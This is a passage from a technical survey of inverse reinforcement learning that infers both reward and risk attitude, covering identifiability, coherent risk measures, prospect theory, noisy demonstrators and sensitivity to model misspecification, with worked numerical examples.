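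So a curved utility can remove some of the ambiguity of ordinary IRL. Suppose the agent takes the safe action. The shaped reward can't explain this choice under any increasing utility, because the risky action then yields a sure 0.5 and the safe action a sure 0.45. The original reward explains it if U is sufficiently concave. But a linear utility also explains it if the reward in the good state is 0.8, because the risky action is then worth only 0.4 on average.

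A second environment can also help, because shaping depends on the transition probabilities. If the good state came up 80% of the time, the risky action would be worth 0.8 on average under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, carried over unchanged, it would still be worth 0.5. An observer could then tell the two rewards apart even from the choices of a risk-neutral agent.

### What existing methods assume

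Four methods come close to estimating reward and risk attitude together. All of them fix something in advance to deal with the ambiguity, and two of them fix the reward or the risk attitude itself.

#### Known features of the cost

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, estimate both an agent's cost function and its attitude to risk, but their agent doesn't have a utility function. It minimises a coherent risk measure, which here means that it judges an action by its highest expected cost over a set of probability distributions. The observer estimates this set to learn the agent's attitude to risk.

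Two assumptions make identification possible. The first is that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The second is that the risk measure is coherent, which implies that doubling every cost doubles the measured risk. The model therefore has no curved function of total cost that could undo a relabelling, as U could in the coffee example.

The unknown probabilities and weights still appear only as products. Singh and colleagues treat each product as a separate unknown, which makes the problem for a single decision a linear programme. For example, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two outcomes and weights of 0.4 and 0.6 for two features give the products 0.28, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.18. Adding the products for one feature gives its weight, and adding those for one outcome gives its probability.

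The programme may also return 0.4, 0.3, 0 and 0.3. These numbers have the same sums, but no pair of weights and probabilities produces them, because a product of zero needs a factor of zero, which would make another of the four numbers zero too. Recovery is therefore generally only approximate. In a simulation with three features and three possible disturbances, 200 demonstrations produced weight estimates that clustered tightly around the true values.

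This approach becomes intractable over several decisions, so Singh and colleagues switch to maximum likelihood, assuming that the agent is more likely to choose action sequences with lower risk-adjusted cost. They tested this version on ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car carried on, accelerated or slowed down, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. With about a minute of training data per person, the model predicted behaviour better than a risk-neutral one, especially in dangerous situations.

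The model assumes that drivers know the possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. A driver who expected the car to brake half the time would keep a long distance without being especially averse to risk. Singh and colleagues intend their set of distributions to cover both caution and uncertainty about the probabilities, so it can't separate the two.

#### A known reward and a short formula

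Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, take the reward as given and fit a curve from prospect theory, so their problem is closer to utility learning. The agent applies the curve at each step to the difference between how well things turned out and how well it expected them to turn out. With a reference point of zero, the curve is

v(y) = k₊y^ζ₊ for gains and v(y) = −k₋(−y)^ζ₋ for losses.

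Identification depends mostly on the known reward and this four-parameter formula. The agent also chooses better actions more often, at a rate the observer knows in the experiments.

Even so, the behaviour does not determine all four parameters. In the experiments, the agent values an action by finding the number z for which the average of v(outcome − z) is zero. Doubling both k₊ and k₋ doubles this average for every z but leaves the solution unchanged. These two parameters can affect what the agent does only through their ratio.

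Ratliff and Mazumdar tested five simulated agents in a grid world, with 1,000 recorded runs. They measured success by the total variation distance between the true and learned policies, which is 0 for identical policies and 1 for completely different ones. The average distance was 0.015 to 0.047 for the curve above, and 0.010 to 0.013 for a version they smoothed around the reference point.

A second test fitted both versions to 10,000 samples generated from an agent with the original curve. Both gave an average distance of 0.015, which is not surprising because the two curves have nearly the same shape. The result shows that a good match to the policy can't confirm which formula the agent uses.

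#### Visible money in a known market

Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, study an investor who decides at every moment how much to consume and what share of their wealth to hold in stocks. The investor maximises

E[∫ β_t U₁(c_t) dt + β_T U₂(X_T)],

where c_t is consumption at time t, X_T is wealth at the end and β_t is the weight on time t. The observer wants to infer both utilities and the weights. Unlike U, the utility of consumption applies at each moment and not to the total.

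Cao and colleagues give sufficient conditions under which the investor's optimal plan determines all three unknowns. They assume that the observer sees the amounts of money and knows how the market behaves, and that both utilities are increasing and concave. Randomness matters here too, because they cite an earlier result by Cox and others that infinitely many utility functions produce the same consumption pattern when wealth evolves without it.

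The textbook version of this model, Merton's problem, shows why the observer has to know the market. An investor with constant relative risk aversion R puts a share (μ − r)/(Rσ²) of wealth in stocks, where μ − r is the extra return on stocks over bonds and σ is the volatility of stocks. If the extra return is 4 percentage points and the volatility is 20%, a share of 50% implies R = 2. If the extra return is 8 points, the same share implies R = 4.

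For estimation, Cao and colleagues use a simpler discrete-time model with an infinite horizon, a constant discount rate and a utility function with unknown parameters. They prove that the likelihood is concave near the true parameters, which helps a search that starts nearby but does not guarantee that one starting further away will succeed.

#### A risk measure chosen in advance

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) treats the reward for each state and action as random and tries to recover its whole distribution. The method looks for rewards under which the observed agent's return distribution comes as close as possible to first-order dominating the learner's. A distribution that first-order dominates another has at least as high an expected utility under every increasing utility function, so this part of the method doesn't require knowing the agent's utility.

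The learner still needs an attitude to risk to choose its own policy, and Wu and colleagues fix one before each run. In most experiments, the learner maximises the average of the worst 5% of returns. The other constraints on the inferred reward are a prior over rewards and a chosen family of reward distributions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not recover a unique true reward, and they leave learning the risk measure to future work.

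In the first test, a simulated risk-averse agent could walk to either of two goals in a 5 × 5 grid. One goal had a reliable reward, while the reward at the other was random, with a mean and variance of 1. The agent chose the reliable goal in 9 of 10 runs, and the method correctly found that the other goal's reward had a high variance. But a risk-neutral agent would have made the same choices if the other goal's reward had been lower on average. The method found high variance because it assumed, correctly in this case, that the agent was risk-averse.

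Wu and colleagues inferred rewards from 159 sequences of spontaneous mouse behaviour and compared them with recorded dopamine levels. The average inferred reward and average dopamine level had a correlation of about 0.3. This is some outside evidence, because they didn't use the dopamine data to fit the model, but dopamine is only a rough stand-in for reward.

They also ran the method on simulated robots with ten demonstrations per task. The table gives average returns over five runs.

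| Task | Distributional method | Copying the actions | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,469 | 2,828 | 3,540 |
| Hopper | 886 | 346 | 892 |
| Walker2d | 1,526 | 1,321 | 1,478 |

The demonstrators had also been trained to avoid bad outcomes, so the assumed attitude to risk was roughly right from the start. Wu and colleagues report that the exact risk measure makes little difference as long as it isn't too far from the demonstrator's. That is reassuring for imitation but a problem for inference, because if several risk measures work about equally well, performance can't show which one the agent has.

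### The set of compatible pairs

None of these methods describes every pair of reward and utility functions that fits the behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli leave learning the two functions together to future work. As of October 2026, no published paper appears to characterise the full set of such pairs.

One obstacle is that the set of pairs is not convex, unlike the feasible utility set for a known reward. Suppose the agent takes a coffee over an even chance of a lunch, and set U(1) = 1, so that U(x) must be at least 0.5. These two pairs both fit:

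| | Reward for a coffee | U(0.2) | U(0.5) | U(0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Second pair | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Averaging the two rewards gives x = 0.5, and averaging the two utilities gives U(0.5) = 0.305. An agent with this average pair would take the gamble, so the pair doesn't fit. Therefore, no list of linear inequalities on the rewards and the values of U can describe the set of pairs that fit.

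For any fixed reward, though, the compatible utilities form a convex set, and the earlier linear programme can check whether any exist. An observer could therefore solve one programme for each candidate reward in a list. With a single unknown such as x, 100 candidates would cover the range fairly well. With ten unknown rewards, the same spacing would require 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, programmes, so the observer would first have to restrict the reward, for example to a weighted sum of two or three known features.

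## When people do not maximise expected utility

Every method so far, for known or unknown rewards, assumes that the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function. If it doesn't, the feasible utility set may be empty, as it is for the Allais choices, and the observer can at least tell that something is wrong. But if the set still contains utilities, all of them may be misleading, and the observer can't tell this from the set.

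Suppose an agent values money linearly but treats a probability p of the better prize as if it were p². The observer offers it a choice between x euros for certain and a gamble that pays 1,150 euros with probability p and otherwise nothing. The agent is indifferent when x = 1,150p², so p = √(x/1,150). The standard gamble method takes this p as the utility of x, so the observer infers a square-root utility function, although the agent's is linear. More gambles of this kind will fit the same function, so they won't reveal the error.

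Now the observer offers the agent a choice between 1,050 euros for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 1,150 euros. The square-root utility function predicts that the agent will gamble, because the gamble has an expected utility of 32.77 and the certain 1,050 euros has a utility of 32.40. But the agent values the gamble at 1,000 + ¼ × 150 = 1,037.50 euros, so it takes the 1,050 euros.

With that choice in the record, no utility function fits. An observer who tolerates small errors could still miss the problem. Under the square-root utility, taking the sure sum loses only about 1.1% of the utility scale, so a tolerance of 2% would wrongly keep that utility in the set.

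### Coherent risk measures

Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, replace the unknown utility with a coherent risk measure, so the observer has to infer a convex set of probability distributions. Every such measure satisfies four axioms:

- An action that costs no more than another in every event is no riskier.
- Adding a sure cost to every outcome raises the risk by that cost.
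- Multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
- The risk of two costs taken together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Conversely, when there are finitely many possible events, every rule that satisfies these axioms corresponds to such a set.

A driver's choice of gap behind another car can reveal the set of braking probabilities the driver considers possible. Suppose the gap is u car lengths. The ideal gap is 4 if the car in front brakes and 0 if it doesn't, and the loss is the squared distance from the ideal. If the probability of braking is q, the expected loss is q(4 − u)² + (1 − q)u², which is lowest at u = 4q. A driver who considers any q up to 0.4 possible, and prepares for the worst case of q = 0.4, keeps a gap of 1.6 car lengths.

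An observer who knows the costs can work backwards from the gap. At the driver's best gap, the worst-case expected cost must come from a distribution for which that gap is optimal. For a gap of 1.6, this is q = 0.4, with an expected cost of 3.84. No distribution in the driver's set can make the gap cost more, so

2.56 + 3.2q ≤ 3.84,

which means that q is at most 0.4. With more events, each choice still gives one linear inequality on the probabilities. It cuts the space of distributions with a flat boundary and removes everything on one side, and a linear programme finds the cut.

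If the driver always chooses optimally, the remaining set always contains the true set. Singh and colleagues prove a limit result for strictly convex costs and optimal choices observed from states throughout a region. With enough of these choices, the observer can use the remaining set to predict the driver's action in every state of that region, even if it is larger than the true set. But the method cannot undo a cut, so one careless choice can make the result permanently wrong. If the driver carelessly keeps a gap of 0.8 once, the observer concludes that q is at most 0.2.

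#### The driving experiment

Majumdar and colleagues asked ten people to follow a simulated car with a joystick. Every two seconds, the car chose one of five speed settings, with probabilities that the participants did not know. The researchers fitted the model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another. The table gives the average error in predicting the gap between the cars, for some participants and for the group.

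| Participant | Coherent risk measure | Risk-neutral model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very cautious) | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 8 (close to risk-neutral) | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| Average of all ten | 5.85 | 5.96 |
| Average without participant 9 | 5.21 | 6.00 |

The coherent model predicted eight of the ten people better, by up to about 30%. Its average advantage was less than 2%, though, because it did so badly on participant 9, for whom the inferred set included almost every possible distribution. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the model may have needed more training data for that person. In the later study with a steering wheel and pedals, Singh and colleagues report an average improvement of about 22% for one very cautious driver.

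The alternative model in both studies was risk-neutral. The 2017 paper calls this model expected utility theory, but the model has no curved utility function. The experiments therefore support modelling the drivers' attitude to risk, but they don't show that a set of distributions models it better than a curved utility function.

#### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk is a coherent risk measure with a single parameter, α. It is the average of the worst share α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero only the worst outcome matters. It also equals the worst expected value over all distributions that give no event more than 1/α times its true probability.

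If the other car brakes with probability 0.2, a driver who prepares as if the probability were 0.4 has α = 0.5. The observer can therefore identify α from one choice, but only by assuming that a single number describes the driver's whole attitude to risk.

### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight than equal gains, and replace probabilities with decision weights. An observer therefore has to infer a reference point, a value curve for gains and losses, and a weighting function.

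What we can infer from a choice about an agent's other parameters, such as its loss aversion, depends on its reference point. Suppose the agent can take 50 euros for certain or an even chance of 150 euros or nothing. It values gains linearly, counts each euro lost as λ euros, and doesn't distort probabilities. If it already regards the 50 euros as its own, the gamble offers a gain of 100 or a loss of 50, which is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 50λ. The agent then takes the 50 euros if λ is above 2. If its reference point is zero, nothing counts as a loss and it gambles whatever λ is.

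Loss aversion by itself is compatible with expected utility. If the reference point stays at a fixed return and the agent uses true probabilities, the value curve is a utility function with a kink. Choices depart from expected utility when the reference point moves or when the agent uses decision weights in place of true probabilities.

The weights are difficult to separate from the curve because a standard gamble reveals only a combination of the two. The observer can avoid this problem by keeping the probabilities the same in every question. For example, they offer a choice between an even chance of 100 or 10 euros and an even chance of x euros or nothing, and find the x at which the agent is indifferent. They then replace the 100 with that x and repeat.

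For the agent that treats p as p², x is 130 and then 160. The equal steps show that this agent values money linearly, because the decision weight is the same each time. For a square-root agent with undistorted probabilities, x is about 173 and then 266, and the growing steps show that its utility is concave.

*Gradient-based inverse risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* (2017), an earlier version of Ratliff and Mazumdar's work, also applies their method to a model of passengers' ride-sharing decisions. The model's transition probabilities and rewards are based on a company's prices and travel times.

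### Objectives that depend on state visits

In another family of models, the agent maximises a concave function of how often it visits each state and takes each action. Çelikok and colleagues describe a ship's captain choosing among ports with rewards of 10, 5 and 1, near dangerous water with a reward of −100. The captain is prone to mistakes and steers for the port worth 5 because the route there leaves more room for error. Standard IRL excludes the captain's true rewards because under those rewards only the direct route to the best port is optimal.

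The compatible rewards are defined using a game in which every member of a large population follows the same policy. The reward for a state and action is the slope of F with respect to how often that pair is visited, calculated at the population's current visit frequencies. An earlier theorem shows that a policy maximises F exactly when no member of a population following it can gain by switching to another policy.

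For example, suppose F is the entropy of the time a robot spends in three rooms, which is highest when it divides its time equally. If the population spends half its time in one room and a quarter in each of the others, the slopes of F are about −0.31 for the first room and 0.39 for the others. A member that spent all its time in one of the less visited rooms would gain about 0.35. If the population spends a third of its time in each room, the slopes are equal and no member can gain.

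To test a candidate reward, the observer holds the visit frequencies fixed, solves an ordinary decision process and checks whether any policy does better than the observed one. Because the reward can now depend on every possible set of visit frequencies, the observer in practice has to choose a limited family of functions in advance.

Expected utility does not need this machinery, because it is linear in how often each final total occurs.

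### Noisy choices and imperfect demonstrators

Many models assume softmax choice, in which an agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β is how consistently the agent picks better actions. Rawat and Rust explain how economists derive the same formula for an agent that makes no mistakes, by assuming that each action has an additional random payoff that the agent can see but the observer can't. Both interpretations predict the same choice frequencies, but an apparently bad choice is a loss under the first and may be the right decision under the second because of the hidden payoff.

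As with unknown rewards, the frequencies also show how much better one action is than another. Suppose the square-root agent in the wallet example chooses by softmax at the counter with β = 1. It plays safe 72% of the time with an empty wallet and gambles 59% of the time with 1,000 euros. The logarithms of the odds are 0.95 and 0.36, so even without knowing β, the observer can infer that the expected-utility advantage of playing safe with an empty wallet is 2.6 times that of gambling with 1,000 euros.

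Softmax noise cannot explain the Allais choices. The difference in expected utility is the same in both pairs, so an agent with one utility function and one β would choose A over B exactly as often as C over D.

#### Declared limits on mistakes

An observer who doesn't want to assume a particular kind of noise can instead use an upper limit on losses, as in the linear programme for utilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for unknown rewards and several demonstrators, each with a declared limit ε. A reward is compatible if every demonstrator's loss under it stays within that demonstrator's limit, and linear inequalities describe the set of compatible rewards.

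Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to its limit, on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. For example, if the others visited 50 pairs and the new demonstrator spends 20% of its time on other pairs, the set must shrink when the new demonstrator's limit is below 0.2/50 = 0.004, on a scale where all rewards add up to 1.

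Kim and colleagues also give two conditions under which the remaining rewards are nearly compatible with truly optimal behaviour. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that behaviour and has a small limit. The second is that every seriously wrong reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator's limit, which can hold even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. They construct cases where the first condition nearly guarantees that their method succeeds, but two common alternatives, one based on softmax-like noise and one on ranking the demonstrators, keep a large error.

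These guarantees, including those for utilities, hold only if the limits are not too small. In the earlier two-step task, a risk-neutral agent who takes a₁ by mistake loses 0.05, so a limit of 0.05 keeps the agent's true utility function in the set, but a limit of 0.04 removes it. An observer who combines several people's choices in this way must also assume that those people share one utility function.

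#### Mistaken beliefs

Rawat and Rust describe the agent's choices as based on its beliefs about what its actions will lead to. Those beliefs may differ from the transition probabilities the observer uses. A risk-neutral agent who thinks the 150-euro toss succeeds only 30% of the time values it at 45 euros and takes the guaranteed 50 euros instead. An observer who assumes the agent knows the odds are even would conclude that it is risk-averse.

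Telling the agent the odds, or letting it watch many tosses, should correct a mistaken belief about them. If the agent still takes the 50 euros, it is more likely to be averse to risk, or to underweight known probabilities, than to be mistaken about the odds.

### How much a small error in the model matters

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how far an inferred reward can be from the true one when the observer's model of behaviour is slightly wrong. Their measure of distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and can be as high as 1. They treat 0.5 as very large.

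They prove that if the observed policy may be slightly wrong and the observer allows a wide enough range of rewards, no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1. For example, a softmax agent with β = 1 picks an action 50.025% of the time if it values that action 0.001 more than the alternative, and 49.975% of the time if it values it 0.001 less. The behaviour is almost the same even though the preferences are opposite. The distance measure does not account for how weak those preferences are, so the result does not mean that acting on the wrong reward would always lose much reward.

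Small errors in the assumed transition probabilities can also rule out any guarantee below 0.5. Suppose a reward function includes a term that adds M if a coin lands heads and subtracts M otherwise. An observer who thinks the coin is fair can include this term without changing the behaviour they expect. If the probability of heads is actually 51%, the term has an expected value of 0.02M, which outweighs the rest of the reward once M is large enough. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a slightly wrong discount factor. An error in β, however, does not change the ranking of policies, because it only rescales the inferred reward.

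These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of them. The restriction is extreme when the observer knows the reward, because the observer then can't add hidden bets. If an agent misjudges the probability by 0.02 in a single standard gamble between the lowest and highest returns, the measured utility shifts by 0.02 of the scale.

Errors can grow when the observer combines gambles. With H = 2 and indifference probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, the earlier formula gives U(1) = 1. If the agent underestimates the chance of the better outcome in the first gamble by 0.01, it becomes indifferent at a stated probability of 0.02, and the formula gives U(1) = 1.33.

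According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers can improve the behavioural model by adding more detail by hand or by trying to learn the model from data. Learning the model is difficult if preferences are also unknown. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring the simplest combined explanation does not let an observer learn both the model and the preferences from one data set. The agent that treats p as p² presents the same problem, because its choices between standard gambles fit both a linear value curve with distorted probabilities and a square-root utility with true ones.

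### The case for expected utility

Lazzati and Metelli defend their model partly by appealing to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. They add that planning and learning are practical, and that an observer can apply the inferred utility to another task.

The axioms also keep the plans of an agent that maximises expected utility consistent. Suppose instead that an agent in the wallet example wants the highest average over the worst half of its returns. Before the task begins, the worst half consists of the runs with an empty wallet. Tossing the coin gives an average of 75 euros in those runs and playing safe gives 50, so the agent plans to toss. But once it is at the counter with an empty wallet, the worst half of its returns from tossing is nothing, so it prefers the safe 50. To interpret its choices, an observer would have to know whether the agent keeps to its original plan.

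Critics reply that axioms about how people should choose are poor evidence of how they do choose. Singh and colleagues cite Matthew Rabin's theorem (2000) on what caution over small amounts implies, and several decades of experimental evidence against expected utility.

A simple version of Rabin's argument starts with someone who has a concave utility function U and who, at any level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing 100 euros or gaining 110. The next 110 euros must therefore add no more utility than the last 100 did. Because U is concave, its slope must fall to at most 10/11 of its value over every 210 euros. Adding up these shrinking slopes shows that no gain, however large, can raise utility by more than 2,310 times the current slope. Losing 1,680 euros lowers utility by at least 2,400 times the current slope, because U gets steeper as wealth falls. This person must therefore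 refuse an even chance of losing 1,680 euros or winning any amount.

The argument works only if the agent refuses the small gamble at every level of wealth. The square-root agent refuses it only when it has less than about 551 euros, so it avoids the absurd conclusion. A defender can also apply U only to money earned in the task, which allows a wealthy person to be cautious over small sums. But this defence gives up some of the model's main advantage, because a utility function for earnings in one task may not apply to savings or to another task.

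The usual alternatives to expected utility do not explain most of the inconsistency that Dembo and colleagues found. A coherent risk measure whose set of probability distributions includes the true one can also never explain why an agent would prefer a gamble to receiving its average prize for certain.

### Observations that separate the models

The most useful tests change a choice in a way that should not matter under at least one of the models. The table shows whether an agent without noise could switch options in response.

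| Change to both options | Expected utility | Coherent risk measure | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same sure sum to every outcome | Yes, unless U is linear or exponential | No | Yes, if the reference point stays fixed |
| Multiply every amount by ten | Yes, unless U is a power function | No | Yes, for some value curves |
| Describe the same final amounts as losses instead of gains | No | No | Yes |
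| Replace a part that both options share | No | Yes | Yes |

An expected-utility agent whose choices never respond to either of the changes in the top two rows must be risk-neutral. If an agent's choices never respond to either change, but it prefers 45 euros for certain to an even chance of 100 euros or nothing, then no utility function fits its choices, though a coherent risk measure might.

Changing the probabilities can distinguish between explanations that fit the same initial choice. When the probability of braking is 0.2, three drivers could all keep a gap of 1.6 for different reasons. The first maximises expected utility, with disutility proportional to the cost raised to the power 2.21. The second uses conditional value-at-risk with α = 0.5, and the third prepares for any probability up to 0.4, whatever the true one is. If the probability falls to 0.1 and the drivers know it, they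 keep gaps of about 1.38, 0.8 and 1.6 respectively.

Daniel Ellsberg proposed a test of how people choose when they do not know the probabilities. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People tend to prefer the known urn when drawing red wins 10 dollars, and they still prefer it when black wins instead. No single belief about the unknown urn can explain both preferences if they are strict, because anyone who expects fewer than 50 red balls must expect more than 50 black ones. A range of beliefs can explain them. If a person thinks the share of red could be anywhere from 40% to 60% and judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff, a bet on either colour is worth 4 dollars from the unknown urn and 5 dollars from the known one.
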